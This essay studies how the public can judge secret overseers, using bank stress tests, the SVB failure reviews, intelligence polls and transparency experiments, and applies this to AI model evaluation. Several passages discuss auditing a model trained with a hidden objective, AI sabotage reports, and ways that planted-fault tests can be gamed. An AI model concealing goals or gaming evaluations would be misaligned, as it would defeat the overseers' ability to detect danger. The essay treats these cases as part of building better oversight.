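The Fed has been more open about its rules for supervising banks than about the ratings it gives them. It published its supervisory operating principles in November 2025 and updated them in May 2026, according to its *Supervision and Regulation Report* (2026). This is close to Thompson's second-order publicity, because the public can debate how examiners should work without learning which banks are weak.

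### Publishing the results for 19 banks

In 2009, during a financial panic, bank supervisors did tell the public which banks were weak. Investors didn't know how much banks would lose on bad loans or what the government would do with the weakest ones. In February the Treasury announced a stress test of the 19 largest American bank holding companies, which held about two-thirds of US bank assets.

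*The Information Value of the Stress Test and Bank Opacity* (Peristiani, Morgan and Savino, 2010) describes how the stress test worked. Each bank estimated its losses and profits over two years, once for the expected economy and once for a deeper recession in which house prices fell another 22% in 2009. More than 150 supervisors and other specialists from three agencies challenged and adjusted the estimates, then calculated how much capital, the cushion that absorbs losses, each bank would need to add.

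The supervisors published their method on 24 April and the results on 7 May. Ten banks had gaps of $0.6 billion to $33.9 billion, totaling $75 billion. In an ordinary examination, both the assumptions and the results are secret.

To find out whether investors learned anything, the researchers looked at "abnormal returns", meaning the part of a share's movement that the wider market doesn't explain. They used data from the year before the crisis to estimate each bank's usual relationship with an index of financial shares:

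expected return = α + β × index return

The abnormal return is the actual return minus the expected one. If a bank has α = 0 and β = 1.2, and the index rises by 5%, its shares should rise by 6%. If they rise by 10%, the abnormal return is 4 percentage points. The researchers added up the abnormal returns over the three days around each announcement for the 18 publicly traded banks.

Publishing the method barely moved the tested banks' shares. When the results came out, shares in the banks without capital gaps didn't react reliably either, which suggests that investors had already guessed which banks were sound. Shares in the banks with gaps rose, probably because analysts had expected larger gaps, totaling $100–200 billion. But among banks that investors had expected to have similar gaps, shares did worse at those whose actual gaps were larger. Peristiani and colleagues concluded that investors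 had known which banks were short of capital but not by how much.

That conclusion depends on knowing what investors expected. The researchers inferred this from how each bank's shares had moved in February, when the Fed's chairman indicated that the government wouldn't use the test to nationalise banks. Without this step, the published gaps explained almost none of the share movements. The sample of eighteen banks was also small, and all three researchers worked for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, part of the system that ran the test. Other economists later found that the 2009 results had no effect on share prices, though most studies of stress tests have found that they give investors useful information. The evidence that investors learned something from the published results is decent but not conclusive.

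The results were also evidence that the supervisors had not been captured by the banks. Some analysts had expected a whitewash, but a captured supervisor would have been unlikely to announce that more than half of the country's biggest banks needed more capital. A sceptic could still reply that the total was suspiciously low.

Announcing a weakness is much safer when a remedy is ready. Publication didn't cause the runs that supervisors normally fear, partly because the government had promised capital to any bank that couldn't raise it privately.

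The supervisors also tested all 19 banks at once under the same assumptions, so readers could compare them. Bank supervisors don't need a bank's goodwill to get access, unlike METR, which avoided such comparisons between AI companies.

The Federal Reserve now stress-tests banks every year, and in October 2025 it asked for public comment on the models and scenarios it uses (Federal Reserve, 2025). In February 2026 it left the related capital requirements unchanged until 2027 so that it could take the comments into account (Federal Reserve, 2026). Disclosing the models lets outsiders find mistakes in them, but it also lets a bank cut the risks that the models measure and take on others that they miss.

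### What came out after a bank failed

Silicon Valley Bank, which the Federal Reserve supervised, failed on 10 March 2023 after a severe run. It was the third-largest bank failure in American history. Seven weeks later the Fed published a review of its own work, written by staff who hadn't directly supervised the bank but had full access to the files. The Fed also released a wide range of supervisory material that it normally keeps confidential, because of the "exceptional nature of these events" (Federal Reserve, 2023).

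In its review of Silicon Valley Bank's failure, the Federal Reserve (2023) admitted that its supervisors hadn't fully appreciated how vulnerable the bank was as it grew, and hadn't done enough about the problems they did find. The bank had 31 open supervisory findings when it failed, about three times as many as similar banks.

This kind of disclosure gives the public a skewed sample. Suppose examiners find 100 weak banks, quietly get 95 of them to recover, and publish the files on the five that fail. Every published file will describe a failure, although the examiners succeeded 95% of the time. To judge the examiners, people would also need to see some files on banks that had recovered. The OCC's idea of releasing old ratings could provide them, but only after 25 years.

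The release also didn't settle who was to blame. The Fed's inspector general and the Government Accountability Office (GAO) each published a review within a year. Then Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, hired an outside firm, Starling Trust Sciences, to do another. The Federal Reserve's *Independent Review of the 2023 U.S. Bank Failures* explains that internal staff wrote the 2023 review quickly and with a limited scope, and that the new one "is not about assigning blame".

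In a July letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), Senator Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, disputed the firm's independence. Two of the earlier reviews had named looser bank rules as a contributing factor. Bowman had voted for those rules, and Randal Quarles, who led the changes, had chaired a recent Starling report on bank supervision. Warren also said the Fed hadn't answered questions about how it chose the firm or what it was paying. She asked for an investigation by the Fed's inspector general, Michael Horowitz, who had earlier investigated the Carter Page case.

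Campbell (2026) reported in June, in *Fed SVB probe pledges to be apolitical. Observers aren't so sure*, that Starling's lead investigator had promised "facts, not politics". Bowman (2026) announced the first results on 18 September in *Speech by Vice Chair for Supervision Bowman on initial findings*. According to Law360's *Fed 'Risk Aversion' Contributed To SVB's Failure, Report Says*, the results attributed the bank's failure to a "culture of risk aversion" and scattered decision-making among the Fed's supervisors, not to deregulation. EconoTimes' *Fed's Bowman details bank supervision overhaul after SVB failure* reported that by the end of November Bowman was citing the review in testimony about restructuring the Fed's supervision.

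The findings suit the official who commissioned them, but that doesn't make them wrong. The 2023 review also found that supervisors were slow to act, and Warren isn't neutral either, since she has long opposed the looser rules. Campbell (2026), in *SVB report explores existing record, leaves new insights for later*, noted that the preliminary report mainly assessed the three earlier reviews. Outsiders can check some of Starling's reading only because the Fed released so much of the record in 2023 instead of just its conclusions.

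### What the Texas polls measure

American intelligence agencies can't show the public most of what they prevent either, yet people rate them highly. Researchers at the University of Texas at Austin have run national surveys on this for years. Busby and Slick explain in *Glasnost for US Intelligence* that the researchers set out to test the claim that more openness would increase the agencies' democratic legitimacy.

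Busby, Nguyen and Slick (2026), in *Public Attitudes on U.S. Intelligence (2023-2024)*, report the latest published results. In 2024:

- 83% of Americans rated the agencies effective at preventing terrorist attacks, and 80% at discovering hostile governments' plans
- 48% rated them effective at protecting privacy
- 62% thought they played a vital role in protecting the country
- 12% saw them as a threat to civil liberties, and 5% thought the country no longer needed them.

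The researchers ask about the agencies in several ways and break down the answers by party, age and other characteristics. To identify well-informed people, they ask respondents to name the presidents of Turkey and France, which tests general knowledge more than knowledge of spying. Their article doesn't give sample sizes or margins of error, so small changes, such as the rise from 58% to 62% in those who called the agencies vital, may be due to chance. Slick is a former CIA officer and Nguyen worked for military intelligence, but they also report the unflattering answers.

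The 83% reflects much more confidence than quiet years alone can justify. Some of it may come from news of foiled plots, but politics clearly affects how people see the agencies. Between the 2020 and 2021 surveys, as Joe Biden replaced Donald Trump, the share of Democrats who called the agencies vital rose and the share of Republicans fell significantly, according to the Intelligence Studies Project's *2021-2022 Public Attitudes on US Intelligence* (2023). Both parties were judging the same record of preventing attacks, so that record alone can't explain why their views moved in opposite directions. In 2024, 15% of people who disapproved of Biden saw the agencies as a threat to civil liberties, compared with 6% of those who approved of him.

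Six years of efforts to be more open didn't remove the concern about privacy. The Intelligence Studies Project had already found no sign in the 2021 and 2022 results that such programmes were having an effect. The polls can't show that openness failed, because nobody knows what people would have thought without it, and many people may never have noticed the efforts. The concern may also be reasonable, since much of what the agencies released, such as the rulings on the FBI's improper searches, gave people good reasons to worry.

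The main limitation of these polls for studying secret oversight is that they measure trust in the agencies, not in their overseers. Someone could trust the CIA and still think the Senate Intelligence Committee is useless. Busby and Slick found in their first survey that few Americans understood how the oversight works. It would be hard to measure trust in an overseer that most people have never heard of, and AI overseers are likely to have the same problem.

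### Near misses

If disasters are too rare to judge an overseer by, more frequent events, such as near misses, can provide better evidence. Suppose near misses happen independently, on average twice a year under a useless overseer and once a year under an effective one. Five near misses in five years would have a probability of about 17.5% under the effective overseer and 3.8% under the useless one. That result favours the effective overseer by a factor of 4.6, compared with 1.14 for five years without a disaster.

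The calculation works only if the public hears about every near miss. A useless overseer that has ten near misses and hides five publishes the same count as an effective one that has five and reports them all. If people treat a low count as success, the overseer has a reason to define near misses narrowly, as California's law arguably does with reportable incidents. The count should come with a fixed definition and a short description of each case, and someone outside the overseer should be able to search for omitted cases.

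An overseer that wants credit may exaggerate what it has prevented, so somebody who can read its files needs to check its account. After Edward Snowden's leaks in 2013, the NSA's director said that its surveillance programmes had helped stop more than 50 terrorist plots. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent agency whose members could read the classified files, then examined the collection of Americans' phone records. It found no case involving a threat to the United States in which those records had made a concrete difference to the outcome.

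### Problems found and fixed

An AI overseer could publish how many dangerous faults it found before release, how long developers took to fix them and whether anyone tested the fixes. This is usually better than a list of near misses, because it connects the overseer's work to a result. METR did something similar when it published reviews of both the original and revised Anthropic sabotage reports.

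It would be a mistake to judge an overseer only by how many faults it finds. By that measure Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors, with 31 open findings, were doing well. An overseer can also raise its count with trivial faults, and a developer could leave in a few easy ones for it to catch. Grading faults by seriousness would help, but the overseer would control the grades. Policy changes can distort the figures too. Under the Fed's new principles, examiners are supposed to concentrate on serious threats and give less priority to procedural shortcomings. That may be sensible, but a fall in findings after November 2025 wouldn't show that banks had become safer.

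### Planted faults

An outsider can measure how well an overseer detects problems by secretly planting some. Suppose a tester plants 20 faults and the overseer finds 18. That result is about 1,600 times as likely for an overseer that normally catches 90% of faults as for one that catches half. The public would learn far more from one such test than from decades without incident, and the overseer could publish the score without revealing what the faults were.

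Airports test their screeners by sending undercover testers through with banned items. In 2015 ABC News reported that testers had got such items past American screeners in 67 of 70 attempts. A similar test for AI would give evaluators a model deliberately trained to hide something. Anthropic's researchers tried this in 2025 with a model that had a hidden objective. Three of four teams found it, and the team that failed was the only one without access to the model's internal workings and training data. So a planted fault can also show whether an overseer has enough access to do its job.

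When testers plant faults for an overseer to find, the easiest way to cheat is to warn the people being tested. In 2006 an official email told airport staff about undercover tests and described some of the testers. A friendly tester could also plant faults that are easy to find, and an overseer might learn to recognise artificial ones. Even if nobody cheats, the score covers only the kinds of fault the tester thought of. A tester who doesn't answer to the overseer should choose the faults, decide when to plant them, and mix them into ordinary work. Somebody must also make sure the planted faults never reach a model that the public uses.

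### Audits of the overseer

An outside auditor can look at everything the other methods miss, such as whether the overseer dropped a case under pressure. But as the dispute over Starling shows, an overseer that hires its own auditor can choose a sympathetic one, limit the questions or time the audit to support a decision it has already made. The auditor may also struggle to get evidence. Warren's letter, in the Senate Banking Committee's files, cited a Politico report about investigators who had trouble reaching former officials and getting documents, and a firm that wanted the Fed's help with its legal costs if Congress questioned it.

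Congress could instead choose the auditor for AI and set the audit's scope. The GAO reviewed the Silicon Valley Bank failure without needing the Fed to hire it, but it has no role under the executive order on frontier models. A GAO audit could still be selective, since members of Congress have political reasons for asking some questions and not others. Publishing the auditor's instructions before the work starts would show people which questions Congress had left out, even if the findings had to stay secret.

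## Experiments on openness, secrecy and perceived legitimacy

Audits and planted faults would give people better evidence about a secret overseer, but that doesn't always change what people think. Political scientists have tested how openness and secrecy affect trust and perceived legitimacy, mostly with vignette experiments. Participants read a short story about a decision and then all answer the same questions. The researchers randomly vary one detail of the story, such as whether the decision was made at a public meeting, so a difference in answers between the versions comes either from that detail or from chance. These experiments don't test whether the decision-makers are in fact trustworthy or legitimate.

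### Reasons given after a closed meeting

Much of this research comes from the University of Gothenburg in Sweden. Jenny de Fine Licht, Daniel Naurin, Peter Esaiasson and Mikael Gilljam compared transparency in process, which lets the public watch a decision being made, with transparency in rationale, which means publishing the reasons for a decision made in private.

Their participants were upper secondary school students. They read about a conference where representatives of students and teachers, along with the principal, set rules on mobile phones in classrooms and on formal complaints against teachers. De Fine Licht and Naurin (2010), in *Open Procedures and public legitimacy*, describe five versions:

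1. The representatives met in private and announced only their decisions.
2. They met in private and explained their reasons afterwards.
3. They explained their reasons, and students could also watch the meeting by webcam.
4. As in version 3, but participants also read an extract in which the representatives argued respectfully and were willing to change their minds.
5. As in version 3, but in the extract the representatives bargained, with demands and threats.

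The students then rated how fair the procedure was. They rated the closed meeting without reasons significantly less fair than every other version, and the respectful debate significantly fairer than the two closed meetings and the webcam alone. Ratings for the closed meeting with reasons, the webcam alone and the bargaining session didn't differ significantly.

*Does transparency generate legitimacy?*, a 2011 working paper by De Fine Licht, Naurin and colleagues, concluded that decision-makers can gain legitimacy simply by carefully justifying a closed decision afterwards. The version published in the journal *Governance* in 2014 has the same conclusion.

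This result is encouraging for overseers who can't open their meetings, but it doesn't prove that giving reasons works as well as a webcam, because the study could have missed a small difference. The students also knew enough about phones in classrooms to judge whether the reasons made sense, but most people who read that a model failed a classified hacking test couldn't tell whether the test was any good.

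De Fine Licht and Naurin discuss several ways openness could increase legitimacy, which have different implications for public summaries. A suspicious citizen will dismiss an official's reasons as empty talk, and needs either to watch the official at work or to hear from somebody independent. A more trusting citizen assumes the reasons are sincere and considers whether they are good. People may also feel respected when an official explains a decision. A public summary could therefore work well for people who already partly trust the overseer but have little effect on suspicious people, whom it most needs to convince.

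Letting people watch doesn't always solve this problem, because officials can move the real discussion elsewhere. After cameras arrived at meetings of the European Union's Council of Ministers, the former commissioner Margot Wallström said "we are gaining weight", because participants now held much longer private lunches beforehand. An AI agency that had to publish its minutes might start settling difficult cases by phone.

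### When people would rather not know

Openness can also reduce trust. In another of de Fine Licht's experiments, ordinary citizens read newspaper articles about a health authority that stopped funding in vitro fertilisation to spend more on psychiatric care for adolescents. The articles varied in whether doctors or politicians had decided, whether a citizens' panel had advised them, and how favourably the article presented the decision. A control group read about the decision but not about who had made it or how.

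The control group had the most trust in health care institutions, significantly more than even people who read a favourable article describing citizen participation.

The likely explanation is what the psychologists Alan Fiske and Philip Tetlock call a taboo trade-off, such as putting a price on a human life. Most people accept that a health service has to make such choices, but they find it upsetting to see somebody make one. De Fine Licht (2014) argues in *Policy Area as a Potential Moderator of Transparency Effects* that openness is less effective when a decision involves trade-offs over life, death or well-being. In her doctoral thesis of the same year, *Magic Wand or Pandoras Box?*, which was based on five experiments, she also found that openness can do harm in such cases. But she found that giving people mainly the reasons for a decision can work as well as more demanding kinds of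 openness, or better.

AI overseers face similar trade-offs. Suppose a new model would speed up medical research but slightly increase the risk of a biological attack. An honest account of how officials weighed the two could reduce public trust in them more than a bare "approved" would. An agency concerned only with its popularity would leave the trade-off out of its summary, although the public has a strong claim to know about it. Trust ought to fall if the account reveals incompetence or corruption.

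People are also bad at noticing how open a decision was. *Transparency actually*, by de Fine Licht, reports an experiment with 1,099 participants in which those who thought the decision-making was open considered it fairer and were more willing to accept the result. Their impression of openness came largely from what outside sources told them, and the decision's actual openness had no direct effect on whether they accepted it. If this holds for AI, the words "independently reviewed" in a news report could matter more than the quality of the review.

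### Small effects on trust, more consistent results on corruption

The meta-analysis *Can Sunlight Disperse Mistrust?* (2022) averaged 436 effects from 49 studies of how openness affects trust in government. The average effect was positive, at 0.13.

Researchers usually express such averages either as a correlation or in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's answers spread. An effect of 0.13 is small on both scales:

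- As a correlation, it would mean that openness accounts for 0.13², or about 1.7%, of the differences in trust between people.
- In standard deviations, it would mean that the average person in the open group trusts the government more than about 55% of the people in the closed group do. With no effect at all, the figure would be 50%.

The effect was weaker for openness about decision-making, the kind that matters most here. It also didn't rise steadily with the amount of openness, so publishing twice as much won't necessarily bring twice the trust.

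*25 Years of Transparency Research* (Grimmelikhuijsen, Porumbescu and Cucciniello, 2017), an earlier review of 187 studies published between 1990 and 2015, gives a better idea of what openness is good for. The table shows how many of the empirical studies found that openness improved each outcome.

| Outcome | Improved | Got worse | Mixed | No effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in government | 7 | 3 | 4 | 1 |
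| Perceived legitimacy | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Accountability | 6 | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| Corruption | 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Financial management | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

These study counts are small and don't measure the size of the effects. But openness seems to improve officials' behavior more reliably than it improves public opinion of them, which is a good argument for openness even if it never makes an overseer popular.

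The results on trust also depended on the method. Surveys tended to find a positive link between openness and trust, while experiments and case studies more often had negative or mixed results. The experiments are probably the better guide, because survey respondents who already trust the government may assume it is open.

Stephan Grimmelikhuijsen's experiments have had mixed results. In 2010 he showed people different amounts of information about a local council's meetings. Those who read the fullest minutes thought the council less competent than people who read none, and those who got a restricted version thought it less honest. In a 2018 study with Gregory Porumbescu, though, information about how a local government made a decision increased trust in it. The 2010 result suggests that publishing a heavily redacted report could make an oversight body seem less honest.

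### A regulator that punished somebody

The experiment closest to AI oversight is about Dutch regulators. *Can decision transparency increase citizen trust in regulatory agencies?* (Grimmelikhuijsen, Herkes and colleagues, 2019) reports on a sample of 1,546 people chosen to resemble the Dutch adult population. Each participant read about the regulator for financial markets, education or health care.

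A control group read only a general description of the agency. Everyone else also read that the agency had caught an organisation breaking the rules, given it a year to improve and then punished it. Some read nothing more, while others also read how the agency had reached its decision, the reasons for it, or both. All participants then answered nine questions about the agency's competence, honesty and concern for the public.

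People who read about the decision trusted the agency more. The researchers measured the effect with partial eta-squared, the share of the differences in trust that the treatment explains, after setting aside the effects of the other things the experiment varied. It can be worked out from the published F statistic, which was 7.91 with 4 and 1,531 degrees of freedom:

(4 × 7.91) ÷ (4 × 7.91 + 1,531) ≈ 0.020

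So what people read explained about 2% of the differences.

The increase was significant for the education and health inspectorates but not for the financial regulator. Giving reasons helped more than giving the other kinds of information only for the education inspectorate, whose decision participants considered the hardest of the three. This suggests that an explanation helps most when people can see that the decision involved a dilemma.

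An AI overseer probably has more in common with the financial regulator, whose work is technical and which few people know much about. Only 28% of participants said they had a reasonably good idea of what the financial regulator did, compared with 54% for health care and 59% for education.

The experiment also has a weakness that matters for secret oversight, because participants may have trusted the agency more for what it did than for being open about it. The control group didn't read about any decision, while the other groups learned both that the agency was open and that it had caught and punished a rule-breaker. Participants generally liked the punishment better than the second chance, which fits this explanation. A better test would include a version in which the agency openly did something doubtful. Three authors also worked for the agencies in the study, and senior inspectors corrected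 the stories, which made them more realistic but perhaps also more favorable to the agencies.

If people do respond mainly to seeing a regulator act, AI overseers should publish the cases in which they refuse a model or demand changes. Publishing refusals would also give the public good evidence of the overseers' diligence.

### Why secret information looks better

Secrecy can make information more convincing. *The Secrecy Heuristic* (Travers, Van Boven and Judd, 2014) describes three experiments on American foreign policy. In one, 97 people recruited online gave more weight to secret information than to public information when making recommendations about foreign political candidates.

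In one experiment, participants read two government papers from 1995 that took opposite sides on whether the United States should stop a sale of fighter jets between two other countries. One came from the State Department and the other from the National Security Council. The researchers picked one of the papers at random for each participant and said it had been classified. Most people thought the paper described as classified was more accurate and better reasoned, according to the researchers' account, which Schneier quotes in *Secret Information Is More Trusted*.

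The third experiment found the same preference for a secret National Security Council document. *The Secrecy Heuristic* also reports that people judged others' decisions more favourably when those decisions relied on secret information.

Treating secrecy as a sign of value is a heuristic, a rule of thumb that people use when a question is too hard to answer properly. It has some basis, since governments do try to hide their most valuable information. But officials also classify things out of habit or to avoid embarrassment. The federal framework for testing AI models is seven pages long, and people who can't read it may imagine something more impressive.

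The participants in these experiments could read the secret documents, but the public usually can't read an AI overseer's files. This difference might weaken the effect, because people have no document to admire, or strengthen it, because they can't see any mistakes.

*Unnamed but Reassuring* (2024) reports two survey experiments with nationally representative samples on covert action, in which a government hides its role. Messages from unnamed officials increased support for covert action more than messages from named ones. Regardless of political party, people took the unnamed officials' messages as a sign that the policy was succeeding.

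This finding is unfortunate because a named official has more to lose from being wrong, which by O'Neill's standard is a reason to trust them more. Much of what the public heard in December 2026 about the weaknesses in encryption came from unnamed sources, so some people may have been more reassured, or more worried, than the evidence justified.

### Why people still dislike secret decisions

People who are impressed by secret information may still object to secret decision-making. Juhl and Hilpert (2019), in *Wheeling and dealing behind closed doors*, asked 2,575 Germans in 2017 to rate an imaginary agreement between the European Union and Australia. Half rated a trade agreement and the rest an environmental one. Some learned nothing about the negotiations, some read that the public could follow every step online, and some read that the talks were secret until the negotiators published the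 result.

Every version described the same effects of the agreement. On a scale from 1 to 6, people rated it 0.40 points lower when they read that the talks had been secret than when they read nothing about the talks. Secrecy also cut the chance of a favourable rating by about 16 percentage points on average. Openness raised the rating by only 0.14 points, and it made no clear difference to ratings of the environmental agreement, which most people already liked.

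Saying nothing about the talks got a better rating than admitting they were secret, so officials have a reason to hide the secrecy itself. Doing so would turn what Mokrosinska calls a shallow secret into a deep one, and she thinks only shallow secrets can be legitimate.

People become more forgiving of a secret policy when it succeeds. *Why So Secretive?* (Myrick, 2020) describes three experiments, each with 1,000 American adults. Participants read about a foreign crisis, such as a dictator torturing his people, and a secret or public American operation to deal with it. They rated the government's actions from 1 to 7, then learned whether the operation had worked and rated the actions again.

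| Experiment | Effect of secrecy before people knew the result | Effect of secrecy afterwards | Effect of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Soldiers, or money and weapons | −0.60 | −0.16 | +1.20 |
| 2. Soldiers, sometimes against public opinion | −0.57 | −0.29 | +1.21 |
| 3. Secrecy had no military advantage | −0.89 | −0.55 | +1.19 |

In the first experiment, a secret success scored about 4.2 and a public failure about 3.2. Myrick repeated that experiment with another 1,000 people who learned the result before giving any rating, and secrecy mattered even less. She also expected people to be especially hostile to secret operations that used force or went against public opinion, but found no evidence that they were.

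AI overseers can't expect the same forgiveness, because the public usually won't know whether they have succeeded. They are more like the government in the first column, which is running a secret operation with a still unknown result. If a disaster happens, people will probably judge the secrecy and the failure together.

The larger penalty in the third experiment suggests that people object most to secrecy that serves no purpose. Myrick (2023), in *Public Reactions to Secret Negotiations in International Politics*, tested several official justifications for secret negotiations on American adults. They generally disliked secret talks, but were more accepting when the talks involved sensitive information or when secrecy made an agreement more likely, and less accepting when the government wanted to avoid criticism at home.

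These distinctions are sensible and roughly match the argument for hiding an AI test's questions but not its legal basis. But participants in an experiment can take the stated motive as true. A real government that wanted to avoid criticism would probably say it was protecting sensitive information, since people find that more acceptable. Someone who has seen the files would have to check whether that was its real reason.

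The two sets of findings are compatible because people were judging information in one and procedures in the other. Secrecy can signal that information is valuable, which makes people more inclined to believe it. It can also mean that outsiders had no chance to object, which makes the procedure seem unfair. A person could believe that the NSA has the best AI tests and still think it shouldn't decide in private which models are dangerous.

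The public might believe an overseer's careless verdict because it came from classified tests, yet refuse to accept a careful one because officials reached it in secret. These studies examined the two effects separately, so they don't show which would be stronger in AI oversight.

### How far the results apply to AI

Surveys show that many Americans doubt their government's ability to regulate AI, but they offer little evidence about secrecy. In a Pew Research Center survey published in April 2025, 62% of American adults and 53% of AI experts had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively. Later that year, a Pew survey of 25 countries found Americans almost evenly split on whether they trusted their own country to do it. Differences in the wording of the question may explain some of the gap. Most people couldn't name an AI testing agency, and neither survey measured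 opinions of a particular one.

Some experiments cover AI more directly, though they concern governments' use of algorithms, not officials' oversight of AI companies. In a pair of studies, Grimmelikhuijsen described one algorithm that had helped to refuse somebody a visa and another that had flagged somebody for possible welfare fraud. Explaining the algorithm's decision generally increased trust more than making the algorithm available for inspection, but the effects varied between the two cases. This is similar to the Gothenburg finding that giving reasons can achieve much of the effect of full openness.

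No published experiment appears to have tested how people react to a closed evaluation of a frontier model, and the older results may not apply to one.

The most serious limitation is that participants had no particular reason to think anyone was lying. The Gothenburg students who read that the representatives had explained their reasons could assume those were the real reasons. People who read a summary of a classified test have to wonder whether the summary matches the test. The experiments may therefore exaggerate how much giving reasons would help an AI overseer.

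The experiments also measured opinions soon after participants read a story. Trust in a real overseer grows or fades over years, and one scandal could undo the effect of many good summaries. Participants read the whole story because they were asked to, but hardly anyone will read an AI agency's reports. Most people will hear about them from a journalist, a politician or a friend, so de Fine Licht's finding about outside sources may be the most relevant one.

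People's prior opinions will also affect their judgments. Juhl and Hilpert invented an agreement with Australia because many Germans already had strong views about the real trade talks with the United States. Grimmelikhuijsen and colleagues note that people examine an argument more critically when they dislike its conclusion. Someone who wants AI development to stop will look for flaws in a summary that clears a new model, while an enthusiast may read only the conclusion.

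The effect of the stakes is harder to predict. People may demand more openness when a mistake could kill thousands, or they may defer to experts because the subject frightens them. The health care experiment suggests that some might also prefer not to hear about it at all.

### A summary that raises trust too easily

Most of these studies treat higher trust as a success, but that makes sense only if the institution deserves the trust. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of AI overseers are careful and half are careless. People who see only an overseer's verdict can't tell the two kinds apart, so they rate their trust in both at 50 out of 100.

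| What people see | Trust in a careful overseer | Trust in a careless overseer | Average trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Persuasive summary | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| Informative summary | 65 | 40 | 52.5 |

The informative summary is much more useful than the persuasive one because it creates a 25-point gap in trust between a careful overseer and a careless one. The persuasive summary would look better in an opinion poll, since it raises average trust by 20 points, compared with 2.5 for the informative summary. But it makes people trust a careless overseer more and leaves them no better at recognising one.

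Misplaced trust can do practical harm. If people wrongly believe that somebody competent has checked a model, Congress has less reason to fund better tests, and companies may take fewer precautions when they use the model in hospitals or power stations. Britain's special advocates similarly worried that their presence would make secret hearings look fairer than they were.

An overseer could end up publishing the persuasive kind of summary without meaning to deceive anyone. If its press office tests different wordings and keeps whichever gets the best response, the summaries will gradually become more reassuring, even if the work behind them stays the same. De Fine Licht and Naurin warn that decision-makers can benefit from merely appearing open. If a cleared model later causes serious harm, people who discover that the summaries meant little may stop believing careful overseers as well.

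### The missing experiment

A useful experiment would therefore test whether people can tell good oversight from bad, as well as whether they like it. It could work like this:

1. Researchers plant dangerous faults in some AI models and ask teams of professional evaluators to test the models in private. Some teams get enough time and access to do the job properly, and others don't.
2. Each team gives a verdict and writes a public summary. It earns a bonus for every reader it convinces, so a team that did poor work has a reason to hide it.
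3. Members of the public see either the verdict alone or the verdict and the summary. Some also see a statement from a cleared reviewer who has read the full file, an objection from an adversarial advocate, or a promise to release the file in a month.
4. They say whether they trust the team, whether it was entitled to decide and whether they accept its verdict. They also bet a small sum on whether the verdict was correct.
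5. A month later the researchers release the files, leaving out anything dangerous, and ask the same people again.

The main result would be the difference in trust between teams that did good work and teams that did bad work. If a cleared reviewer's statement raised trust in both by the same amount, it would be promoting the teams without helping people tell good work from bad. The bets would show whether people could use the information, and the final round would show how much trust a team loses when its summary turns out to be misleading.

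The teams would have to know in advance which checks they faced. Releasing a file later is partly meant to make the people who write it more careful, and an experiment that told only the readers about the release would miss this effect.

It would also need many participants. The usual formula for comparing two equal groups, with an 80% chance of detecting a real effect and a 5% risk of a false alarm, is

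n ≈ 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ d²

where *n* is the number of people in each group and *d* is the effect in standard deviations. For an effect of 0.13, that is about 930 people per group. Finding out whether an extra check widens the gap between good and bad teams means comparing four groups: good and bad teams, each with and without the check. For a change of 0.13 in the gap, each group has to be twice as large, which makes about 7,400 people for a single check. The Dutch study had only about 100 people for each combination of agency and story.

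The researchers would also need dozens of summaries from different teams, because otherwise one unusually gifted writer could account for the whole result. That would be expensive, but they could start with a cheaper version that used old models and faults that are safe to publish. This first version would need to test only the public summary and the cleared reviewer, since governments and companies already use both.
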